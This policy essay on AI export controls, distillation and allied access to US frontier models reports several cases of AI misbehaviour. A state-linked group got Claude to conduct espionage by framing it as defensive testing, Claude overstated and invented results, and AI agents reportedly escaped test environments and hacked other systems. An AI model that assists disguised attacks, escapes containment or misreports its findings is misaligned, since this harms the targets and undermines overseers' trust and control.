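On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the catalogue with 40 additions, 14 of them prohibited and 26 restricted. Twenty-three of the additions concern AI, and the rest cover solar power and biomedicine. The revision was a proposal, though some headlines described the controls as already imposed, including *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026).

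China's outright bans are fairly narrow. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, lists the core technology of large models trained on "national key sensitive data" and of agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. A general-purpose model such as Kimi K3 would not obviously fit either description. However, a ministry could interpret "sensitive data" broadly, since developers train on huge collections of text and seldom say what is in them.

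The wider controls cover deploying a model overseas if it contains restricted technology. They exclude use through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A bank in Jakarta could therefore keep sending requests to a model on a server in Shanghai. But the Chinese developer might need a licence to put the same model on a server in Jakarta, whether to make it faster or because the bank's regulator insisted.

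Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, but this does not settle how the next model will be treated, which is the most important question for foreign users. AsiaOne reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, so a developer would apparently still need the ministry's approval before publishing new weights that contain restricted technology, even if the ministry usually granted it.

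Since 16 October, companies have had to register some transfers in advance, and they must keep doing so until the final catalogue takes effect (EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026)). Registration is weaker than a licence, but it lets officials know about a transfer before it happens. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* presents the revision as routine management aimed at no particular country. That description fits the procedure, since the ministry had revised the catalogue several times before, but not the choice of 23 AI technologies three months after the meetings.

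The two governments have ended up controlling nearly opposite things.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main instrument | Voluntary review, with export controls in reserve | Catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies |
| What outsiders can read | The executive order, but not the framework | The draft catalogue |
| Foreign use of a hosted model | Commerce stopped it in June, on doubtful legal grounds | Outside the proposed controls |
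| Publishing new weights | No working entry on the export list | Simplified licence if the model contains restricted technology |
| Weights already public | No practical way to recall them | Exempt |

This partly reflects what each country's companies sell. The leading American models are closed, so Washington can control foreign use of them only by controlling hosted access. Chinese developers became popular abroad largely through open weights, which Beijing can't take back. If Beijing steers foreign users towards hosted access, Chinese companies get paid and it can turn the service off later.

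### The encryption precedent

Washington has tried to restrict software exports before. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. They could get permission for 40-bit keys fairly easily, and Netscape sold a 40-bit browser abroad and a 128-bit one at home. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the export version in eight days by trying keys on spare computers.

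Strong encryption spread abroad despite the controls. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally post to Europe, and volunteers there later scanned a printed copy of a newer version into a computer. Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption products, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 of them from 35 countries. The Clinton administration lifted most of the controls in January 2000.

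The controls weakened the security of ordinary people abroad, who posed no threat and used whatever encryption came with their browser. They did little about actual threats, because anyone with serious secrets could get PGP. The harm also outlasted the policy, since researchers found in 2015 that many websites still accepted export-grade keys, which let attackers break into connections.

Once a published model is on thousands of disks, export controls on it are as hopeless as they were on the encryption program PGP. But PGP ran on any home computer, while a frontier model needs a great many chips, and a government can restrict those. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. A frontier model is also out of date within a year or so, while a good encryption program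 from the 1990s may still keep a secret today. So a government that failed to contain one model could still keep the next from getting out, and during a rapid capability jump the next one would be much more valuable.

A hosted model is easier to contain than PGP was, because customers never receive a copy they could republish. Some of its ability can still leak through distillation, or through accounts that users share or resell. But those leaks are slow, and the developer can watch for suspicious use, which no government could do with PGP.

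American courts also helped end the encryption controls. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish his encryption code, and judges accepted that source code could be protected speech. Weights are a harder case because nobody reads them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. But they think restrictions on releasing open models or on hosted access would still raise the problem of prior restraint, where the state blocks speech before it happens. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear and would build speech protections into any licensing law to be safe. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

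### What developers can still decide

An American developer can release an ordinary model when it likes. If the model is near the top in cyber ability, the developer can still legally refuse the review, but it would risk Commerce responding with an export control. OpenAI disliked the arrangement but chose not to take that risk. Developers have more freedom to withhold a model than to release one, because Washington has no general licensing law that makes them hand it over, though De Mooy mentions the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, as one way to compel them. An American company that wanted to publish its weights would probably have more legal protection than one selling hosted access to foreigners.

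A Chinese developer could still serve foreigners from computers in China but would lose some of its freedom to publish weights. It also has less room to resist if the ministry asks for more than the catalogue requires, since it cannot expect a court to treat its weights as speech. How much of that freedom to publish it loses depends on how quickly and how often officials grant the simplified licence, which no one can know until the system has handled a model Beijing would prefer to keep. Foreign governments that want Chinese weights therefore have a fairly good reason to download the current ones now.

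## How China can reach the frontier without American permission

Anthropic had barred Chinese companies from its models well before the US government withdrew Fable 5, yet US agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Fable 5's answers. Chinese developers can also build models with their own research and chips, and Chinese spies can use American models under false names or try to steal their weights. A capability jump in the United States would make some of these routes harder and others more tempting.

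### What Kimi K3 could do

The best public test of a Chinese model against the American frontier is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, but K3 never took full control of a target. The testers also ran K3 on the 32-step simulated network attack that AISI had used to test Mythos Preview. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models finished it in six or seven.

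In April, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps in the same attack. K3 therefore roughly matched an American model that had gone on sale five months earlier.

The testers called their results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting of K3 limited which tests they could run, and K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error is wide. The simulated network was also deliberately built with a route to the end. The American models ran without their outer safeguards, while K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards. An ordinary criminal would get K3's full ability but only a filtered version of the American models, so the gap for that criminal is smaller than the scores indicate.

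Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that K3 solved some long, multi-stage challenges in a suite where GLM-5.2 had solved none, but had no verified successes in a harder one.

Low prices make up for some of the difference in ability. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at the network attack costs $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

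AISI also warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, was more confident and told Elon Musk in June that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Two months later, his company's GLM-5.3 came close to the best American models on ExploitBench, a good start but only one test.

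### The lag in late 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days from when a public closed model first had the same score on a general index to when the open-weight model's weights came out. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November. After a release, the lag grows by a day every day until the next model comes out or the leader's old score is beaten, and by 3 December it had reached 93 days.

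K3.1 Pro also outscores Fable 5 on this index. Less than five months after the US government cut foreigners off from Fable 5, anyone could download a Chinese model with a higher general score.

The gap looks wider on harder tests. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026), the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng reports scores from the newest version of another index by the same testing firm. Fable 5.2 leads with 65, and the best Chinese model, K3.1 Pro, is twelfth with 47. A Kimi model was fourth in the previous version. In late October the firm added real software projects, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. Qi thinks the new tests reveal weaknesses that didn't show up in the old ones. He is probably right, at least about long and difficult work, because developers can't prepare a model for questions they have never seen.

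In October, the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record, but a percentage of an index score doesn't translate into months. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, and blamed export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A lag of about three months on general tests, and longer on the hardest ones, would fit most of this evidence.

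All of these figures compare public models, and either side may have better ones that it hasn't released. ChinaTalk's contributors disagree about what Beijing would do with the first Chinese model to match Mythos. One gives a 45% chance that the state would keep it for itself, while three others say 10% to 20%. If the state kept it, the measured lag would overstate how far behind China was.

### Fewer chips

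Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the best AI chips to China, and it has changed the threshold several times. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200, a strong but older chip, case by case. But Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) described the curbs as tightening in November. Beijing has also pushed Chinese companies to use chips from Huawei and other domestic makers, so China's shortage of the best chips is not due to American policy alone.

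Chinese developers can partly get around US chip export controls by renting chips abroad or buying smuggled ones. ChinaTalk reports that nobody has a confident estimate of how much computing power China has for AI. Satellites can find data centres but can't show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used.

A simple model shows how a shortage of chips turns into a lag. Suppose the leader always has k times as much computing power for training as the follower, and both know the same methods. Each year better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor a, and each side's computing power grows by a factor g. The follower can then match any of the leader's models after

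log k / log (a × g) years

If a and g are both 3, roughly in line with recent years, and the leader has, for illustration, five times as much computing power (k = 5), the lag is about nine months. A lag of three months would mean that k was about 1.7.

If the American advantage in training is much larger than that, Chinese developers must be making up the difference with something else, perhaps better methods or help from American models.

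### Distillation

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their strategy rather than a supplement to it.

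Most of the public numbers come from Anthropic. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the American think tank SCSP, collects Anthropic's allegations against four of the six companies. They cover at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million of these exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba, who used almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days in the spring. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make, which helps explain why developers find distillation hard to stop. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

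Anthropic detected just over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek. Even at 10,000 tokens each, they would total 1.5 billion tokens, or about 0.01% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek says it pretrained its V3 model. This comparison somewhat understates the possible effect of distillation, because a small set of good answers can teach a model a lot in the later stages of training, and Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own service. Still, the exchanges are weak evidence that distillation is the core of DeepSeek's work.

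The agencies' account of DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and both American models came out in the second half of 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later updates, but they can't have helped R1 catch up.

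Chinese officials have denied wrongdoing and defended distillation. China's embassy in Washington said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly called distillation a standard technique, and developers do routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. American companies' terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models, but breaking those terms is not necessarily a crime.

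China's commerce ministry also claims that many American companies have distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open-weight models. The ministry's reply is weaker than it looks, because Moonshot publishes its weights for others to use, while Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese companies.

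Sources still disagree about how much distillation has helped China narrow the gap with the United States. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The history of the gap partly supports both views. SCSP's approximate readings from Epoch AI's index show the American lead shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Nearly all the distillation that anyone has counted came later. The lead grew to about 9 points by November 2025, then fell to 5 by the time K3 appeared in July 2026, after the heaviest reported distillation. Distillation may therefore have mattered more in 2026 than it did for R1, though SCSP warns that benchmark scores alone can't separate its effect from that of Chinese engineering.

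K3's poor results on the hardest exploits may also be a sign of distillation, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. Distillation would explain them if American safeguards blocked most requests for such exploits, leaving few good answers to copy. But a shortage of chips for Moonshot's own training could have had the same result, and GLM-5.3 did much better on the same test within weeks.

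The Chinese military also benefits from distillation. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) draws on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that describe military researchers training systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Chip controls do little to prevent this because a specialised system can be much smaller than a frontier model.

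A jump could quickly end distillation as a route to the frontier if the developer kept its new model private, because outsiders would have no answers to copy. They could still distil whatever weaker model the developer sold, but this would mostly help them catch up with the weaker model.

A short period of sales might be enough to reopen the distillation route. When Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total, interrupted by the government's 18-day ban. If the agencies are right that K3 was trained on Fable 5's answers, Moonshot must have used them late in training and found even those few weeks of access worthwhile. Slower releases and stricter identity checks would give distillers less time and fewer accounts. The agencies also advise developers to alter their models' answers slightly for suspected distillers, which would spoil the copies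 but could give wrongly suspected customers worse answers without explanation.

### Disguised accounts

Spies may only need to use a model, without obtaining a copy of it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state "with high confidence" had used Claude's coding agent for espionage. Woodward and Rogoyski describe it as the first publicly reported cyberattack that AI had carried out largely on its own and at scale. The group targeted about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and got into a small number of them. It got Claude to do the work by presenting it as defensive testing. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in at a few decision points.

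Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, the same month it extended its ban on Chinese-owned companies. A ban on a country's customers evidently does not keep out an intelligence service willing to lie about its identity. The US agencies also describe a grey market of resellers who hide where requests come from, so a user can get an account without being skilled at deception.

Hosted access is still a risky way to run an intelligence operation. The spy's work passes through an American company's servers, where staff can study it, close the accounts and warn the targets, as Anthropic did. Claude also overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check its work by hand.

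A jump would probably make the model more reliable, which would make each day of hidden access more valuable. Access would also be harder to get if the developer limited the new model to organisations it had vetted, because a foreign intelligence service would have to work through one of them. In June the White House was reportedly worried about Glasswing partners with close links to China. Each additional approved organisation gives a foreign service another possible way in. If only the developer's own staff could use the model, the service would have to recruit or deceive one of them.

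### Stolen weights

Stealing the weights is the only one of these routes that could give China a withheld model itself. Whoever copies the weights gets the trained model without paying for the training, and the developer can't see how the copy is used.

None of the best-known leaks and thefts involved a foreign state taking a frontier model. In 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. LLaMA was not the strongest model of its day, but the leak showed how little a restricted release protects weights once they leave the company. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Those secrets concerned the chips and software in Google's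 data centres, not a model.

If China stole a model, it would still need chips to run it. A few racks might be enough for an intelligence agency to find software flaws, but not for a government to supply the whole economy. Chip controls therefore limit what China could gain from a theft, even though they can't prevent one.

During a jump, a stolen model would go out of date sooner than usual, but it might be far more valuable until then. If it could do AI research, Chinese developers could use it to build a successor instead of waiting to steal the next model. A withheld model would therefore be the most attractive target for theft when distillation and disguised accounts had stopped working.

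Anthropic seems to take the danger of weight theft seriously, since the security of its weights was a main reason for delaying its next training run in November. A better model could help the company's security staff as well as its attackers. But the staff would have to apply that help across every system that handles the weights, while a thief would need only one undetected copy.

### A jump from chips and a jump from ideas

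How far a jump would set back China's own developers depends on its cause. The formula for the chip lag gives very different answers:

| Situation | Leader's advantage in computing | Yearly gain from methods | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 5 times | 3 times | 9 months |
| The leader gets five times more chips | 25 times | 3 times | 18 months |
| Methods improve faster, and both sides know them | 5 times | 9 times | 6 months |
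| The leader has a secret method worth five times more computing | 25 times in effect | 3 times | 18 months, until the follower finds the method |

In the third row the lag shrinks, but China is no better off. Progress is faster, so a six-month lag now leaves it as far behind in capability as a nine-month lag did before, and the leader still gets five times as much out of the same methods. A jump from shared ideas therefore leaves the capability gap unchanged, while a jump from chips or secrets widens it.

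Training methods may not stay secret for long. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It did not publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later and published an account of its method. The US agencies say DeepSeek had been copying reasoning from American models, so distillation may also have contributed to R1. But knowing that a method works saves a competitor many failed experiments and makes the spending easier to justify. OpenAI's published loss curve may have helped competitors with pretraining in the same way.

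A developer that wanted to keep a jump to itself would have to hide the results as well as the method, which is hard while selling the model or raising money. It would also have to keep its staff, because a researcher who moves to a competitor can bring an idea without taking any files. Ideas spread more easily than advanced chips, which a follower has to buy, smuggle or learn to make.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. They want to know how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. Their division also helps with a jump. If the leaders withheld their new models, the homegrown part would continue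 at its old pace and much of the derived part would stop growing, so the gap would widen even if nothing went wrong in China.

Qi suspects that something like this has begun. He argues that American models now help to build their successors, and that this may be a bigger reason than chips or distillation why the United States has pulled ahead again. The drop in Kimi's ranking is weak evidence for this, because the firm changed its tests at the same time and because, on Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro had the shortest lag at release of the models he lists. Chinese developers can also use their own models for research.

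If Qi is right, a jump would be much harder to copy than o1 was. DeepSeek had one main idea to work out. Research by AI could produce hundreds of small improvements a month, most of them never published, and a Chinese developer would have to find its own equivalents with a weaker model and fewer chips. A lag of a few months could then grow much longer unless somebody stole the weights or the American companies sold the model.

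## What allied and middle-sized states can bargain with

France, Canada and Britain have no developer as close to the frontier as China's, and they can hardly steal weights from an ally they rely on for defence. So they have to persuade an American company to sell to them and the American government to allow the sale. The loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was the first real test of how well they could do that.

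### Protests in June

Canada's government got access to Mythos earlier that month, according to Rieger's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (2026). The country's AI minister had called this access essential to protecting Canadian institutions (Geist, 2026). When the order came, Prime Minister Mark Carney was careful not to blame Washington. Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation." He also said Canada would be wrong to accept the situation and not diversify.

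President Emmanuel Macron of France called the order "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026), though he was glad that US officials saw the danger in such models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying. A think-tank researcher told Fortune (2026) that the other six members of the G7 were "quite annoyed and upset".

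The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order, and the heads of the leading AI companies joined them for lunch. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use advanced American models for cyber defence, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Macron argued that sharing was in Washington's own interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be cut off at any moment. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that the lunch produced nothing binding. Accounts differ on whether the leaders discussed the order. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says they did not, while Macron told reporters he had made a forceful plea for access.

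Public access returned two weeks later, after Anthropic's own talks with US officials, and there is no public evidence that the summit played a part. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, thinks some allies wrongly assumed that something so bad for them must be about them, when Washington was worried about domestic security and had not seriously considered anyone else. If he is right, protest had little chance of working. An ally needs something that makes American officials or companies consider it before the order goes out.

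The allies may also want different things. Geist wants a legal assurance that Canadian firms will face the same security requirements as American ones or, failing that, a place for Canada in the queue ahead of other allies. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), published nine days before the order, recommended bargaining as a bloc. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest asking for published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and a remedy when supply stops. Priority for Canada would undermine the bloc, which has the best chance of winning the legal assurance Geist prefers.

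### Data centres in return for access

Leicht's main proposal, "compute for access", relies on American developers being short of chips and power. The host country offers quick permits and cheap electricity for a large data centre. In return, the developer promises in writing to sell there whatever it sells in the United States, which Leicht calls access parity. He told 80,000 Hours that a big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months, so a country that could get a gigawatt running in one or two years would have a good offer.

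Leicht would make a data centre's electricity supply conditional on continued access to the company's models, so a company that withdrew them would be left with idle chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion. If the owner writes that off over five years, an idle year wastes about $8 billion, and 18 idle days, the length of the June controls, waste about $400 million. The threat of such losses might stop a company from withdrawing access for commercial reasons, but it would not stop one that faced criminal penalties at home for maintaining access.

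The contract would also have to cover cases where American law forces the company to withdraw a model. Many commercial contracts excuse a party that is obeying the law, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers who lose a model by government order usually have no contractual remedy. A host could insist on the right to cut the power anyway, but few companies would agree to that without getting a lot in return. Using that right would also hurt the host if its hospitals and ministries were running older models in the same building.

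Leicht expects the companies to lobby Washington for an exemption, because they would have billions of dollars at stake in the host country. He doesn't expect the contract itself to bind Washington. Lobbying could succeed when a rule takes months to write, but in June Anthropic had 90 minutes. Amazon, the kind of company that would own such a data centre, had also been the one to report the jailbreak.

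Commerce's June order barred Canadians from using Fable 5 but not Americans. Americans lost access too only because Anthropic could not tell the two apart and withdrew the model from everyone. When the interviewer raised the order as an objection, Leicht called it a red herring, because British customers had no less access than American ones. He added that a model safe enough for every firm in the United States can't be much of a security risk in allied countries.

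Leicht accepts that a data centre gives its host less bargaining power when the model is restricted, as Mythos is. The host's firms and agencies would also have to meet security standards, probably written in Washington, that would cover their ties to China. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that hosting computing power in France might help in negotiations but would not prevent a cutoff.

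No deal so far is known to guarantee parity. Britain's technology agreement with the United States stalled after American negotiators brought in food safety standards, and OpenAI backed out of a related data centre project, citing copyright rules and energy prices. OpenAI also partly withdrew from a project in Norway, which Microsoft took over. The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024 and has a framework with Washington for a five-gigawatt campus. In exchange, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Leicht thinks it could not have asked for much more, because getting Washington to export chips at all was hard.

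Contracts like these protect better against ordinary commercial trouble than against a complete cutoff. Leicht separates three risks for an importer: rising prices, a supplier that diverts scarce capacity to other customers, and a complete cutoff. A country can limit the risk from rising prices by making it easy to switch suppliers, and the risk of diversion by spreading its purchases over several data centres and developers. But it can't stockpile AI capability as it would oil, so it needs a model it can run itself to protect against a cutoff.

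### Lithography machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. American developers depend on chips made with these machines. European politicians often mention this dependence as a source of influence, but Leicht thinks they usually overrate it.

He does see one use for it, which he calls a "coercion shield". If a group of allies were building its own frontier model and Washington blocked it from buying American chips, the group would withhold EUV machines, raw materials and, if Japan and South Korea had joined, memory chips. Its only demand would be that Nvidia be allowed to keep selling to it. Nvidia prefers to have many customers and depends on these supplies, so it would have strong reason to lobby Washington on the group's behalf.

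The same threat would be a poor response to suddenly losing access to a model. Chip factories would keep running the machines they already had, so American developers might not feel a halt in deliveries for a year or more. Refusing to service installed machines would do damage sooner, but much of it would fall on factories in Taiwan and South Korea. If a jump came from better methods, the leader would already have the chips it needed.

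Washington could also retaliate. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, and Leicht also expects pressure in unrelated areas, such as tariffs or intelligence cooperation over Ukraine. The Dutch government would bear much of this retaliation to secure access that French and German firms want just as much. It might take that risk in response to a permanent cutoff, but a threat to do so over 18 days without Fable 5 would not be credible.

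The influence may not last either. Chatham House says it is unclear which companies will hold positions like ASML's in the 2030s. It regards Google's purchase of the British AI company DeepMind in 2014, for over $500 million, as a warning to governments about letting promising companies go.

### Europe's market and its regulators

The EU has more formal power over AI developers than any other ally. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model and evaluate the model directly or through independent experts. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the classified threshold in the American review. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now also restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, the maximum fine would be about $138 million based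 on 2025 revenue, and could be several times that based on 2026 revenue.

None of these powers can make a company sell anything. The Commission can take a model off the European market, but that would cause the same lack of access Europeans were complaining about in June. Its powers are more useful for finding out what a model can do, which would help European governments prepare for a jump. But RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. If a developer keeps its best model inside the company, the Commission may have no right to see it.

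That limit may soon be tested. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to Reuters, which cited a 4 December Bloomberg report. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act exempts this kind of testing as research.

The investigations would concern safety, but Brussels could also use them to bargain, for example by offering a quick settlement in return for earlier access for European defenders. This would be risky because companies would learn that Europe's safety rules were negotiable, and while chips are scarce, they might also decide that Europe was not worth the trouble.

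Macron's argument at the summit relied on the leverage of buyers instead of regulators. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that growing foreign revenue makes American companies reluctant to cut customers off. But a government order can override that reluctance, as happened in June, and the officials who sign such an order don't lose the revenue.

The French AI and Digital Council wants public bodies to prefer European suppliers, which would give those suppliers more customers and eventually give the state more alternatives. Until then, public employees may have to use worse tools. Leicht claims, for example, that French civil servants spend the first five minutes of every meeting failing to log in to a domestic substitute for Zoom before switching to the telephone.

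### Training a model or only running one

A state that can manage without the American model for a while has more bargaining power. It may not need to train its own model, and Woodward and Rogoyski's main advice to governments is to keep training models separate from running them.

Training programmes for the 2026 frontier models cost an estimated hundreds of millions of dollars each, and projections for a model in late 2027 range from $1 billion to $3 billion. A cluster of 100,000 chips, the normal working unit in 2026, costs another $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power.

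Better methods halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a state that waits three years needs about one twenty-third as much. A determined state can therefore eventually match an older model, but the cost of building a new frontier model keeps rising.

National programmes have not closed this gap. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures show how large some of them are and how much they still depend on others:

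| Programme | Scale | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | About $148 billion since early 2024 | US chips and export conditions |
| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion planned | US rules on technology |
| EU | €200 billion target, with four or five sites of about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips, and electricity at roughly double US prices |
| UK | £2 billion for public computing, and a £750 million supercomputer due in 2030 | Continued access to US frontier models |

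All the planned EU sites together would have fewer chips than the roughly 550,000 in SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in the United States. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. According to Brookings, five American technology companies will spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reports that Canada launched a $2.3 billion national AI strategy on 4 June. That is less than half of one percent of the five companies' spending.

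In an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, about 70% of national projects have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of these partners are American. A government that builds a data centre to avoid depending on American cloud companies may still rely on American chips and software.

Running a model domestically is much more affordable. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state could run capable open-weight or licensed models for its government and critical services for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs a few million more. A state also needs enough chips to run the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked accelerators for Kimi K3. A foreign hosting company could cut off access to an open-weight model as easily as Anthropic cut off Fable 5. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves,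 own enough chips to run them and regularly practise switching over.

This would cover much of cyber defence, including sorting through logs, deciding which patches matter most and reviewing code. It would not match an attacker who had a frontier model. In bargaining, a country with a fallback stands to lose only the gap between the best model and the one it can run. K3 narrowed that gap for most work, but a jump could make it very large within months, just when the country most needed to bargain.

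A state that relies on open weights also needs someone to keep publishing good ones, and either China or the United States could interfere. China may restrict future releases. In July, the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. A letter on behalf of 179 founders and companies urged Washington to keep the models available, and two days later Microsoft, Nvidia and others defended open weights in a joint statement. OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing the opposite view in Washington that week. If such limits extended to allies, Washington would have a say over a dependent state's access to its fallback models as well as its first choice.

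### A shared frontier project

Some governments may conclude that only the best model will do and that Washington won't reliably share it. For them Leicht sees one real answer, which is to build a frontier model together. He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, with data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to limit political opposition | $80 billion |
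| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented chips and converted public supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht admits that his numbers might be off by a lot, and some are inconsistent. For example, 150 senior researchers at his top rate of $8 million a year would cost $4.8 billion over four years, but he budgets $10 billion. The discrepancy hardly matters, because $80 billion of the budget goes to what he calls "a package of bribes": cheaper electricity for industry, payments to host regions and similar measures.

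He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, which could afford $125 billion a year if they really wanted to, since it is about 0.5% of their combined economic output. Britain, Japan and South Korea would be valuable members, but he expects them to prefer their own arrangements with Washington, and American officials would have good reason to offer them better ones. Members would therefore have to pay most of their contribution upfront, with no way to get it back. The project would operate like a private AI company, and each government would deal with it through one senior official.

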